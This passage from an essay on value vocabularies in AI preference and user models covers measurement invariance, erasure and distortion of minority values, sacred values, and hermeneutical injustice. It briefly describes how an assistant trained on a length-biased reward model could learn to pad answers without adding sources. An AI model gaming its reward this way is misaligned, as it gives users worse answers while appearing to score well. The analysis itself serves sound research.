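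One explanation is that the questionnaire was unfamiliar. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a 19-country study in which a short Big Five questionnaire was more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement. It also cites evidence that Schwartz's model fits less well in less developed societies. But Gurven and colleagues found that the Big Five fit no better among Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had attended school, which counts against this explanation. They suggest that the two factors reflect life in small societies. Because they used a translated questionnaire, they could only find patterns among its 44 items. A list written by Tsimane people themselves might have other dimensions.

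### When the same score means different things

Even if the same dimensions fit two groups, their scores may not be comparable. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures a value the same way in each group, so that equal scores mean equal amounts of that value.

Suppose people in two countries rate how important it is to follow customs. In the first country, their answers follow the rule 2 + 0.5f, where f is attachment to tradition. In the second, where people are more inclined to agree with any question, the rule is 3 + 0.5f. Someone with f = 4 would answer 4 in the first country and 5 in the second. A researcher who compares the averages will conclude that the second country is more traditional, though the countries differ only in how people answer.

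Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish three levels:

- Configural invariance: the same items reflect the same dimensions in each group.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how a value relates to other things, such as voting.
- Scalar invariance: the starting points (τ in the formula) are equal too, so researchers can compare averages.

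The example above has metric invariance, since 0.5 is the same in both countries, but not scalar invariance.

The short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey has the same problem. Researchers had to merge some neighboring values because they could distinguish only seven in the data, and those seven had metric but not scalar invariance. A longer questionnaire for the 19 values did better, with metric invariance for all 19 across eight countries and scalar invariance for ten of them.

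Cieciuch and colleagues then reanalyzed the eight-country data with a more lenient test, which allows small differences between countries as long as they average out to zero. All 19 values passed. Simulations suggest that such differences rarely distort comparisons, so the lenient test is probably more useful. But the researchers had already removed nine badly performing items, and they say the result needs confirming with data that represent whole populations.

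User models need a similar check. If an assistant scores users in two countries at 0.8 for tradition, its developers could test whether that score predicts the same choices in both. If it doesn't, they should not treat the two groups as equally traditional.

### Finding values in text

Assistants usually infer values from what people write, but readers disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from X for Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Although participants first had to complete training and pass a short test, the average rank correlation between two people rating the same post was only 0.20.

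That figure overstates the disagreement. If two people each see only one value in a post, and not the same one, they agree on the other 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. The raters still disagreed, though, and on humility and caring a typical rater was about 1.6 points away from the others' average.

This may be partly because people project their own values onto what they read. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly people held a value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

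GPT-4o agreed with people even less than they agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation rose to 0.29 after training on the posts with the most agreement, and to 0.33 when Epstein and colleagues also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. A system can therefore learn something about how a particular person understands "humility", but it still has to use humility as a category.

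Text that AI models write fits Schwartz's list better than text that people write. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 morals that people in 14 language groups had written for summaries of 14 novels, and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini had written for the same summaries. The two models then labeled all the morals with Schwartz's ten values. These are the shares in which they found none of the ten:

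| Model that did the labeling | Morals by people | Morals by AI models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini | 4.8% | 0.1% |

One human moral, "Fate takes strange paths", is hard to place among the ten values. The AI models more often named widely shared values such as security and benevolence. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human morals for resembling AI output, which may have widened the gap. The rows also differ widely, so the share of human morals that fall outside the list depends heavily on which model does the labeling.

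The result is a reason to be cautious about tests like PrefPalette's, whose attribute predictors were nearly perfect on comments written by Llama 3. If AI text expresses the listed values more plainly than human text does, such tests will overstate how well a system identifies values in what people write.

An empty label is also ambiguous. About half the sentences in the news articles and manifestos that Yeste and Rosso used are labeled with none of the 19 values. Many of them probably just report facts, but a sentence expressing a value outside the list would also get no label.

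### What a shared list makes possible

Defenders of these lists can accept most of this criticism. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* argues that few things in psychology hold without exception, and that the Big Five can be a "near universal" that holds in most places. Schwartz's two axes also hold in most places. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that people also tend to rank the values in a similar order, usually with benevolence, self-direction and universalism first and power, stimulation and tradition last.

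A shared list also lets researchers make comparisons they otherwise couldn't, because they can relate the same values to many opinions. When Schwartz proposed his questionnaire to the European Social Survey, he pointed out that most surveys asked about religion, work and politics separately, which gave a piecemeal picture. He reported that, among more than 35,000 respondents, those who valued tradition and conformity were less likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, while those who valued universalism and hedonism were more likely to agree.

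AI developers benefit in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues trained models on one survey and tested them on GLOBE's separate dimensions. The models matched the cultural profiles of the target countries more closely than strong alternatives did, with errors up to 27.7% lower. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the answers more typical of their countries. Imperfect dimensions evidently still carry information, although an answer typical of a country may not suit someone there whose values are unusual.

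People can be compared even if their lists of values aren't exactly the same. Schwartz had people rate each value separately instead of ranking them all, partly so that local researchers could add values without changing the ratings of the core ones. Developers could likewise keep a common core of dimensions for comparison and add others, such as family duty, where users need them.

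## How a vocabulary erases or distorts minority values

An assistant without a dimension for family duty can fail Marta in two ways. It can erase the value, leaving no trace of it in the user model, because the vocabulary has no place for it. It can also distort the value by recording it under a dimension that means something else, or in a form that misstates how the value works. The record that Marta dislikes short answers is a distortion, and so were the records of Iranian Americans who ticked White on the Census Bureau's old form.

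Two other faults can look much the same to a user. In biased scoring, the dimension exists but the system scores some people or answers wrongly on it. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), for example, concerns preference models' bias against African American Language. A model with this bias might give a low politeness score to a polite answer in that dialect. With missing data, the dimension exists but the system has too little information about a person to fill it in. Developers can correct either fault without changing the vocabulary.

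Fairness tests often look for biased scoring. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared eight of the best-performing preference models and found that average scores differed significantly between demographic groups in all of them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used a benchmark of social bias, on which one model preferred the correct answer in 55% of questions about Italians but only 33% of those about East Asians. A model could pass both tests and still erase a value. If it ignores religious observance, its average scores may be equal for every group while observant people still get answers that don't suit them.

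### Erasure in numbers

Suppose answers differ in formality, humor and how well they fit a religious way of life. The three attributes vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Every user gives formality a weight of 1 and humor a weight of 0.8. For 5% of users, fit with a religious way of life has a weight of 2, and everyone else gives it a weight of 0.

For any one person, the variance of the total score u across answers is the sum of the squared weights. Averaged over the population, each dimension therefore contributes (share of people) × (weight)²:

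| Dimension | Share of people | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Humor | 100% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Religious observance | 5% | 2 | 0.20 |

A designer who can keep only two dimensions will drop observance and keep 1.64 of the total variance of 1.84, or 89%. For an observant user, the total is 1 + 0.64 + 4 = 5.64, so the same two dimensions keep only 29%.

This loss barely shows in average accuracy. If the attributes are normally distributed and people always choose the answer they score higher, the two-dimension model predicts all of the majority's choices and 68% of the minority's, for an average of 98.4%. If the designer had dropped humor instead, the average would have been about 79%.

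So a designer who wants the best average is right to leave observance out, and needs no prejudice against religion to do so. Observance should replace humor only if more than 16% of users gave it a weight of 2, or if the 5% gave it a weight of about 3.6. More data about the observant users would not help, because a model with only formality and humor will stay at 68% however many choices it is given.

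The example assumes that answers differ as much in religious fit as in formality. This overstates the contribution of observance, because most questions have nothing to do with religion. However, the few that involve religion may be the ones these users care about most.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a related result for recommendation systems that keep only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. It assumes that the majority and the minority like entirely different things. If the system keeps the majority's patterns but drops the minority's weaker ones, all majority users get their favorite item while minority users get popular items they dislike, even though everyone rates honestly. One remedy in the paper is for majority users to rate the minority's favorites higher than they otherwise would, which is a lot to ask of people who are already well served.

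### Error rates for minority users

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy minorities lose. In one test, where guessing would be 50% accurate, 500 simulated users each preferred one of five styles of answer. The academic style was preferred by 60% of users, the business style by 25%, and three others, including a literary style, by 5% each.

| Model | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
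|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for all users | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized (VPL) | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Personalized (GPO) | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personalized (P-RLHF) | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| With extra weight on minority examples | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The standard model did worse than guessing for minority users, presumably because it kept choosing the answer the majority would have liked. This is hard to see from its overall accuracy of 71.7%. Two of the three personalized models did no better, or hardly better, for the minority. Giving minority examples extra weight improved accuracy for minority users but lowered it for the majority by two points compared with P-RLHF. PAFO avoids that loss by training a specialist model for each group and then training a single model to imitate the right specialist for each user.

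One minority user preferred literary answers. When a prompt asked for three things a job seeker needs, this user should have gotten a rhyme, but P-RLHF scored a plain numbered list 3.8 points higher than the rhyme. PAFO scored the rhyme 0.7 points higher.

These gaps are large but probably not erasure. When Zhao and colleagues trained P-RLHF further on minority data alone, its accuracy rose to 82.7% for the minority and fell to 49.4% for the majority. The model could evidently recognize a literary answer but had learned too little about who wanted one. By contrast, a model trained only on the observant users in the earlier example would still reach only 68%.

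Developers could use this difference as a test by training a specialist model on one group's choices, with the existing dimensions, and checking whether accuracy improves. If it stays low, the vocabulary may lack something the group cares about. Accuracy may also stay low because the group's members disagree with one another or choose inconsistently, so developers should have some of them judge the same pairs twice.

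Results do not always show a gap between large and small groups. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users into persona groups of very different sizes, and its accuracy is 65.2% when every group counts equally and 65.3% when every example does. This is good evidence that a model need not favor large groups. But the method forms the groups itself, so people who share a value it does not detect could be scattered among several groups, and per-group accuracy would not show whether the model serves them poorly.

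Other ways of finding minorities also miss some of them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) counts people as minority users if the majority's vote predicts their choices less than half the time. That picks out people who want the opposite of what most want. It would miss the observant users, who agree with the majority 68% of the time and differ only when religion comes up. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains preference models to be equally accurate for different groups, but it needs annotations or a classifier to identify who belongs to each group, so someone must already have named the groups.

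### Length as a stand-in for sources

Distortion can be harder to notice than erasure because the model seems to have found something. Suppose a community judges answers only by how well they cite sources, with a weight of 1. Longer answers tend to cite more, and the correlation between length and sourcing is 0.6. The vocabulary includes length but not sourcing. If both are measured in standard deviations, a linear model will learn:

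weight for length = (true weight of length) + (true weight of sourcing) × (correlation) = 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The model attributes part of the value of sourcing to length. If someone pads an answer until it is two standard deviations longer and adds no sources, the answer's score rises by 1.2. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 77% chance that the community will prefer the padded version, though its members don't care either way.

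The model can still do reasonably well in tests. When length and sourcing have a correlation of 0.6, the longer of two answers is also the better sourced about 70% of the time. The problem gets worse when developers use the model to train an assistant. Padding is easier than finding sources, so the assistant may learn to write long answers with few citations. Length is no longer correlated with sourcing in those answers, so the 70% figure no longer applies.

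### The case of r/AskHistorians

Something similar may have happened in PrefPalette's profile of r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where people answer questions about history. The profile ranks verbosity and stimulation as the most important of the 19 attributes.

The r/AskHistorians community describes its standards differently. *I run the world's largest historical outreach project* (Gilbert, 2020) lists rules that call for original, in-depth and comprehensive answers, good historical practice, and sources on request. Many members give sources without being asked. The rules collected in *MoMoE* (2025), a project on AI-assisted moderation, also require commenters to know the topic, avoid speculation and cite all quotations. On the subreddit's front page, the moderators ask members to "Upvote informative, well sourced answers".

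None of PrefPalette's 19 attributes covers sourcing, but verbosity could be a proxy for it. According to Perspectives on History (2016), the American Historical Association's magazine, answers by the forum's recognized experts are often as long as undergraduate essays and include links to sources. Li and colleagues attribute verbosity's high rank to the community's standards for "comprehensive, well-researched responses". Someone who saw only the profile would conclude that these readers like long answers.

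This diagnosis is an interpretation, because Li and colleagues did not measure sourcing. They report a correlation of only 0.12 between a comment's length and its votes, so length accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in votes. If length mattered purely as a sign of sourcing, and the two correlated at 0.6 as in the example above, sourcing would correlate with votes at 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2, which is still weak.

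There are other explanations. The rules call for depth, so members may value long answers partly for their own sake. Moderators also remove comments that break the rules, and if most poorly sourced answers disappear before many people vote, the votes will depend more on other things. Finally, PrefPalette's input includes the whole comment as well as the attribute signals, so citations may affect its predictions even though no attribute represents them. In that case its predictions, which are 91.6% accurate in this subreddit, could be sound even if its explanation is misleading.

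Researchers could test whether length is a stand-in for sourcing by having historians rate the sourcing of several hundred pairs of comments. If length no longer predicts votes when two comments are equally well sourced, it was a stand-in. Researchers could also pad a comment with empty sentences and see whether PrefPalette's score for it rises.

Stimulation, which in Schwartz's theory means wanting excitement and novelty in life, raises a similar suspicion. PrefPalette gives it the highest score in examples from r/humor, r/confession and r/blackmirror, a subreddit about a television series. Li and colleagues take this to mean that people everywhere like intellectually engaging content, which is not the same as wanting an exciting life. An attribute that scores highest in such different communities may only reflect whatever popular comments have in common. Li and colleagues do warn that the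 model could rely on spurious correlations.

Votes can also leave out minority interests before any vocabulary is involved. Of the 3,893 respondents to the subreddit's 2016 census, 81% were men and 77% did not identify as a minority. A former moderator told Gilbert that questions about African and South Asian history were rare and tended to get fewer upvotes. Adding sourcing to PrefPalette's list would do little to help members who want more of that history.

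### Values that do not work as weights

A dimension can have the right name and still misdescribe a value. In a weighted sum, enough of one thing can always make up for the loss of another. With Marta's coefficients of 1 for brevity and 2 for tradition, an answer that loses 0.1 on tradition breaks even if it gains 0.2 on brevity. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) use "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common metric and analyze it as a mode of power. In a user model, whoever chooses the formula decides whether one value can be traded for another.

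Some people refuse to make such exchanges. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out trading it against ordinary goods (quoted in Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet*). When the researchers presented trade-offs that put a price on such values, people responded with moral outrage and a need for moral cleansing (reaffirming their own commitments).

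Suppose Daniel does not travel on the Sabbath, and an assistant helps him book flights. Its model of him gives keeping the Sabbath a weight of 5 and each $100 saved a weight of 1. The model predicts an 88% chance that he will refuse a Saturday flight that saves $300 and an 88% chance that he will take one that saves $700, although he would refuse both.

A larger weight only raises the price at which the model predicts Daniel will break the Sabbath. His past choices can't determine the right weight either. If he has refused every Saturday flight, a higher weight always fits his record slightly better, so no finite weight fits best. In practice, designers add a penalty for large weights, and the predicted price depends on the size of that penalty.

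A rule that removes Saturday flights and then compares the others by price would describe Daniel better. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner) proposes that sacred values can make decisions easier because people exclude some trade-offs from the start. But an absolute rule can be wrong too. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade-off they would otherwise reject when someone presents it as routine or tragic. Daniel might fly on a Saturday if his mother were dying. An assistant should therefore treat the Sabbath as a rule and let him decide on any exceptions.

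Duties can also fail to fit a weighted sum because a person can fulfill them. Once Marta has arranged good care for her parents, she may feel free to take the job. But a model with a positive weight for family duty will keep giving higher scores to answers that dwell on her parents, even after she has done what she thinks she owes them.

Averaging tends to hide values that apply only in certain contexts. Someone who fasts during Ramadan may give religious observance a weight of 2 in meal plans for that month and 0 for the rest of the year. Averaged over twelve months, the weight is about 0.17, which is too low during Ramadan and too high at other times. A person who wants formality with elders (+1) and dislikes it equally among friends (−1) could end up with a weight of 0, as if formality didn't matter to them.

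Philosophers have raised a more basic doubt about putting all values on one scale. Suppose Marta thinks neither the job nor staying near her parents is the better choice. She may well still think so if the job paid $1,000 more. Fixed scores cannot represent this, because if the job and staying had equal scores, the better-paid job would have to score higher than staying. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that the options can still be compared, but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

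A defender of preference models can reply that Marta may simply be unsure what she prefers, and that a probability handles this well enough. The extra $1,000 might move the prediction from 50% to 51%, which may be fine as a prediction. But 50% would also describe someone who doesn't care which option she gets. An assistant could reasonably pick for that person, whereas Marta probably wants help thinking the decision through.

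Majorities have sacred values and duties too, so none of these problems is unique to minorities. But developers are more likely to notice a widely shared rule and build it in as a fixed limit, as they do when they train assistants to refuse certain requests. A less familiar rule is more likely to be treated as one more consideration to weigh against the others.

### What it costs to add a dimension

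Adding the missing dimension often helps correct erasure, but the system then has to estimate another weight for every user, including those whose true weight is 0.

In the earlier example, suppose one comparison lets the system estimate a person's weight for observance with a standard error of 2. After 20 comparisons, the standard error is 2/√20, or about 0.45. Many nonreligious users would then appear to have religious preferences, or antireligious ones. To limit such mistakes, designers commonly pull each estimate toward the population average, here 0.1. The fraction of a person's difference from the average that remains after n comparisons is:

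0.19 / (0.19 + 4/n)

Here 0.19 is the variance of the true weights across users, and 4/n is the squared standard error. For an observant user whose true weight is 2, the estimate will average about 0.5 after five comparisons, 1.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 100.

Even an estimate of 1.0 raises accuracy for observant users from 68% to about 89%, if the system already has the correct values for the other two weights. But the remaining errors in the new weight lower accuracy for everyone else from 100% to about 96%. Average accuracy falls from 98.4% to about 95%, so a developer who looks only at the average would conclude that adding observance was a mistake.

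Better assumptions reduce this problem. If designers know that most people have a weight of 0 and a few have a weight of 2, the system can assume 0 until the evidence for 2 is strong. After 20 comparisons, this rule would correctly identify about 94% of observant users and wrongly label only about 0.2% of the others. After five, it would still miss more than half of the observant users. These figures count only comparisons in which religion makes a difference. If that is one pair in ten, the system needs about 200 comparisons to get 20 useful ones.

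Evidence from real users suggests that noise is a serious problem. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They applied this to Community Alignment and to PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Removing the personal part from the Community Alignment model changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they fitted personal weights for new users from five comparisons each, accuracy fell by 1.2 points because the weights had picked up noise.

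The results may mean that people differ less than critics of fixed vocabularies suppose. The method can find large differences. After the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the planted preferences were strong and affected everybody, so the test does not show that the method would find a value that matters to 5% of people on a few topics. Eldagla and colleagues say that their results do not rule out weaker individual preferences, or ones that the data encode differently.

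Adding a new name may also fail to add a new dimension. To interpret their model, the researchers had a language model write examples of 11 concepts, including helpfulness, safety and creativity. The 11 concepts amounted statistically to only about three and a half independent dimensions, and "safety" and "values" were almost identical. For "repetition", examples from two language models produced measures that pointed in opposite directions. Developers who add "family duty" this way should check that it differs from "tradition" and that people who feel such a duty recognize it in the examples.

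Small groups need more data than their share of the population supplies. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 50 of the observant 5%, so an average for that group would have a standard error about 4.5 times as large as one for the whole sample. The Census Bureau dealt with this in 2015 by sampling extra households from smaller groups. AI developers can do the same, but only if they already know which groups to look for.

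## When a missing category is an injustice

A preference model that leaves out religious observance can predict observant users' choices much less accurately than other users' choices. This flaw does not by itself show that anyone has wronged the observant users. There are two main arguments that a missing dimension wrongs people. One starts from their interest in being understood, and the other from the power of whoever chooses the dimensions.

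### Carmita Wood and hermeneutical injustice

In 1974 Carmita Wood quit her job as an administrative assistant in a Cornell University physics laboratory because a professor kept touching her. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells what happened next. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits and an official asked why she had left, she managed to say only that her reasons were "personal". The New York Department of Labor turned her down and later rejected her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, for help and found that every woman in Farley's feminist group had experienced something similar. The group decided to hold a public meeting, needed a name for the subject, and settled on "sexual harassment".

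The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this her main example of "hermeneutical injustice" in 2007. People suffer this injustice when they can't understand an important experience or explain it to others because their group hasn't had a fair chance to shape shared concepts. Wood lost the benefits because the official didn't understand her. On Fricker's account this was unfair, not just unlucky, because women had had little say in the concepts available to Wood.

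Applied to user models, the argument runs:

1. An assistant treats people according to the dimensions in its vocabulary.
2. Some people can't express something that matters to them in those dimensions.
3. The dimension they need is missing because their group had no fair part in making the list.
4. A serious interest of theirs suffers as a result.
5. So the missing dimension wrongs them.

### Testing the argument from understanding

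The first premise is only partly true of current assistants. A language model can read what Marta writes about her parents even if her stored profile has no dimension for family duty. The premise fits better when someone acts on a stored score alone. Giorgia Pozzi's *Automated opioid risk scores* examines software that predicts how likely American patients are to misuse opioids, and describes the harm from these scores as a hermeneutical injustice. A patient can explain her pain to a doctor, but if the doctor relies on the score, the explanation may make no difference.

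The second premise covers several situations, which Fricker (2016) places on a continuum in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*. At one end, people can't fully make sense of their own experience. Fricker puts Wood here, although critics reply that Wood must have understood a good deal if she took her problem to a feminist group. Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is at the other end. He knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him and could explain this to almost anyone, but the police form has no box for it. Groups in the middle have well-developed concepts that outsiders lack. Marta is probably in the middle, since her family knows exactly what she means by owing something to her parents.

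A concept that fits poorly can do as much harm as a missing one. Wood could have truthfully told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that would have left out what was wrong with his behavior. In the terms used for user models, this description would have distorted her experience rather than erasing it.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Almost nobody, including members of majorities, helped choose PrefPalette's 19 attributes. Majorities usually find their concerns on such lists anyway, because the researchers, or the people they survey, are likely to share them. A critic therefore has to show that a particular group would have added the missing dimension if given a fair chance. Bond's Chinese Value Survey, which included filial piety, is evidence of this kind.

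A category can also be missing because few users care about it. A designer who leaves out religious observance for this reason might do the same even if observant users had helped design the system. The designer's lack of prejudice doesn't rule out hermeneutical injustice, since Fricker holds that it needs no individual culprit. But a group can be small without having been excluded. A critic who thinks exclusion caused the gap could ask who made average accuracy the goal. If observant users had no say in that decision, they may have been excluded at an earlier stage.

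The premise is also too narrow. Suppose Marta's colleague Tom feels the same duty to his parents, though his family doesn't expect it. He gets the same bad advice, but his own group may have had every chance to contribute. Clanchy's *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (2023) objects that Fricker's requirement that the victim's own group lacked a fair say can't account for Joe, an educated, white, middle-class man whom Fricker herself counts as a victim. It seems better to require only that some group lacked a fair say, whether or not the victim belongs to it.

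The fourth premise rules out many gaps and suggests an unusual remedy, which is to remove the need to be understood. Wood needed the official to understand her only because her income depended on it. Clanchy points out that with a generous universal basic income, she would not have had to explain herself. Clanchy's *Tackling Hermeneutical Injustices in Gender-Affirming Healthcare* develops this strategy. An assistant could sometimes do the same by showing Marta both the career list and the answer about her parents, without estimating which she would prefer. This won't work where a system has to make a single decision, such as whether to flag a patient.

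Someone might accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion, because a harm with no wrongdoer seems like a misfortune rather than an injustice. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies*, accept that some harms of this general kind are not unjust. Fricker replies that the injustice lies in the arrangements that give some groups less influence over shared concepts, so institutions have to change as well as individuals. Her reply is plausible for a company's user models, since the company maintains the arrangement and can change it.

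### When a group has the concept and others ignore it

In 2012, the philosophers Kristie Dotson and Gaile Pohlhaus drew attention to cases where the people harmed already have the right concepts. Dotson calls this "contributory injustice", which *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) summarizes as dismissing a marginalized group's contributions or forcing them into the dominant framework. Pohlhaus calls the refusal to learn from such a group "willful hermeneutical ignorance".

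Fricker gives an example from Caribbean immigration to Britain after the Second World War. Many white Britons thought the question was whether to accept or reject the newcomers. Mike and Trevor Phillips, writing about their generation of immigrants' children, recall that they never saw it that way, because they were already British citizens and acceptance was not Britain's to give or withhold. Every one of them could have answered a survey with a scale from "rejected" to "accepted" without being able to express this view.

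Cases like this are easier to prove because the group has usually said what it wants, as campaigners for a Middle Eastern or North African census category did. But officials can refuse for reasons other than willful ignorance. They put off that category because people disagreed about who belonged in it. We can test such a reason by asking whether officials accepted similar uncertainty about larger groups, as they did with "Hispanic".

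Quaresmini and colleagues propose to measure injustices of this kind as a deficit:

Δ = |I* − I|

Here I* is the ideal condition, such as a system that takes up all of a group's concepts, and I is the actual one. The paper argues that a deficit can persist in a system that passes the standard fairness tests, which fits the earlier finding that equal average scores can hide an erased value. I* is hard to determine because nobody can count the missing concepts without first asking the group. Even a correct count can miss how much each concept matters. If a group names ten concerns and the profile has room for six, the deficit is four, but one of those four may matter more than the other nine concerns together.

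Users may not know that there is anything to report. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling isolates people, because each person sees different content and can't see what others are shown. This can interfere at three stages:

- Formation: people don't compare experiences, so nobody coins a term for what they have in common.
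- Uptake: a group has a term, but the people who run the system never adopt it.
- Application: a person knows the term but doesn't realize that it describes her own case.

A woman who sees only advertisements for low-paid jobs may know what discrimination is but can't tell whether men see the same ones. Milano and Prunkl also discuss an American health-care algorithm that used past spending as a sign of medical need. Researchers, not patients, discovered that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

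Their argument is about isolation, a separate problem from a missing dimension. A company could add family duty to its profiles and leave its users as isolated as before. But isolation helps explain why a dimension can stay missing. Wood learned that other women shared her experience by talking to them. Marta would have to find other users who had asked similar questions and compare the answers they got. Milano and Prunkl accept that the internet also makes it easier than ever for members of marginalized groups to find one another.

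### How LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan find and make terms

In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in Taiwan, which legalized same-sex marriage in 2019, about six months after a majority voted against it in a referendum. They interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people for about an hour each. They then held design workshops with eight people, two of whom they had interviewed, and built a chatbot called Queerbot. Eleven new participants tried it in five group sessions.

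One woman had noticed feelings for female classmates in elementary school but had no word for them until she found lesbian communities online. A man who had identified as gay reconsidered the label after he began dating a trans man. He read forums and articles by psychologists to work out what "bisexual" and "pansexual" meant. An asexual participant had patiently taught close friends to understand asexuality, but said that supportive comments were hard to find outside the community. The last example is Fricker's middle case, in which a group has a concept that most other people lack.

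The interviews also show that a group's own vocabulary can be rigid. The first woman recalled that everyone in the anonymous lesbian chat apps began by asking, "Which category are you?" She found this helpful, but some later participants thought such labels were too narrow, even if they needed a few to get by in society. They preferred the longer sentences Queerbot used to describe them. People in the design workshops had also asked for a profile that combined labels with free text.

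This is good evidence that fixed labels can leave out what people want to say about themselves, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The study had few participants, most of them university students in northern Taiwan, and none used the chatbot in daily life. Chen and colleagues also interpreted the interviews through Fricker's theory, so the study illustrates the theory more than it tests it. They warn that their own collection of community resources may favor common experiences and make rarer ones harder to see.

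### The argument from authority

A second argument does not depend on harm, or on any group's history of exclusion. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Applied to user models, the idea gives this argument:

1. Whoever chooses the dimensions limits what can affect the outcome.
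2. Limiting what can affect the outcome is a form of power over the people concerned.
3. Anyone who has power over people owes them a justification for how they use it.
4. So whoever chooses the dimensions owes users a justification for the choice.

Marta's case supports the first premise. Although Marta stays the same, the model gives the career list a 33% chance with both dimensions, 62% with brevity alone and 23% with tradition alone.

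In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz defended something like the second premise against political scientists who studied power by looking at who won open disputes. In one of their examples, a professor plans to complain about a policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, for fear of seeming disloyal or finding no support. The minutes show no dispute, yet the institution has kept the issue off the agenda. A list of dimensions can also keep issues from being raised, and a user, unlike the professor, may not even know the list exists.

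In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a third form of power, that of shaping what people want so that they have no complaint. Marta's assistant may have this effect on her if it keeps giving her long answers until she prefers them. Such an effect is hard to prove because it depends on what people would otherwise have wanted. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962, even though the company had said little on the subject.

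How much justification designers owe users should depend on what is at stake and how easily users can go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes the recommendations of a program like Grundy can stop using it, so its designer has little power over them. The objection that users can leave is weaker for a bank, or for an assistant that already holds years of a person's notes, because leaving is harder.

Many political philosophers accept the third premise. Rainer Forst, for example, argues in *The Right to Justification* that people are owed reasons they could not reasonably reject. This does not give each user a veto. Adding a dimension for religious observance can help observant users and make predictions slightly worse for everyone else. A designer could defend either choice, but would have to explain it to the people who lose by it. Better average predictions would be a poor reason to give observant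 users for leaving the dimension out.

Ajmani, Bhatt and Devito (2025) make a stronger claim in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*. Drawing on the experiences of two trans women among them, they argue that people have a right to govern the terms that they and others use to describe their experience. This is persuasive for self-description, since someone who has to answer in another person's terms may end up saying something she doesn't mean. It is less persuasive for every description that others give. For example, a bank may record that a customer missed three payments even if the customer would choose different words.

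### Four hard cases

Suppose a user dislikes exclamation marks and the assistant has no dimension for that preference. The omission harms no serious interest, so it is not an injustice under the argument from understanding. The designer still has to justify it, but it is enough to say that no list can include everything. Outsiders may misjudge what is trivial, though. Someone who has never kept the Sabbath could mistake Daniel's refusal to fly on Saturdays for a scheduling preference.

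Other people may not want a dimension that describes them. Clanchy says that philosophers who write about hermeneutical injustice tend to assume that being understood is always good, and identifies two interests that conflict with this. The first is an interest in not being easily understood. Greater public visibility has made trans people easier for strangers to recognize, including those who might attack them. In 2014 *Time* magazine put the trans actress Laverne Cox on its cover and welcomed the new openness. In 2021 it reported the deadliest year on record for transgender and gender non-conforming people in the United States. Some activists blame the increase partly on visibility. The timing alone can't prove that, since better reporting would also raise the count, but the danger is serious enough to justify caution.

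The second is an interest in not being classified. Clanchy takes this from the French critic Roland Barthes, who happily told readers that he liked peaches but not strawberries. Yet he seems to have resented people using a label such as "homosexual" to explain his work and his life. An assistant can respect this interest by recording that a user asked for shorter answers without deciding what kind of person the user is.

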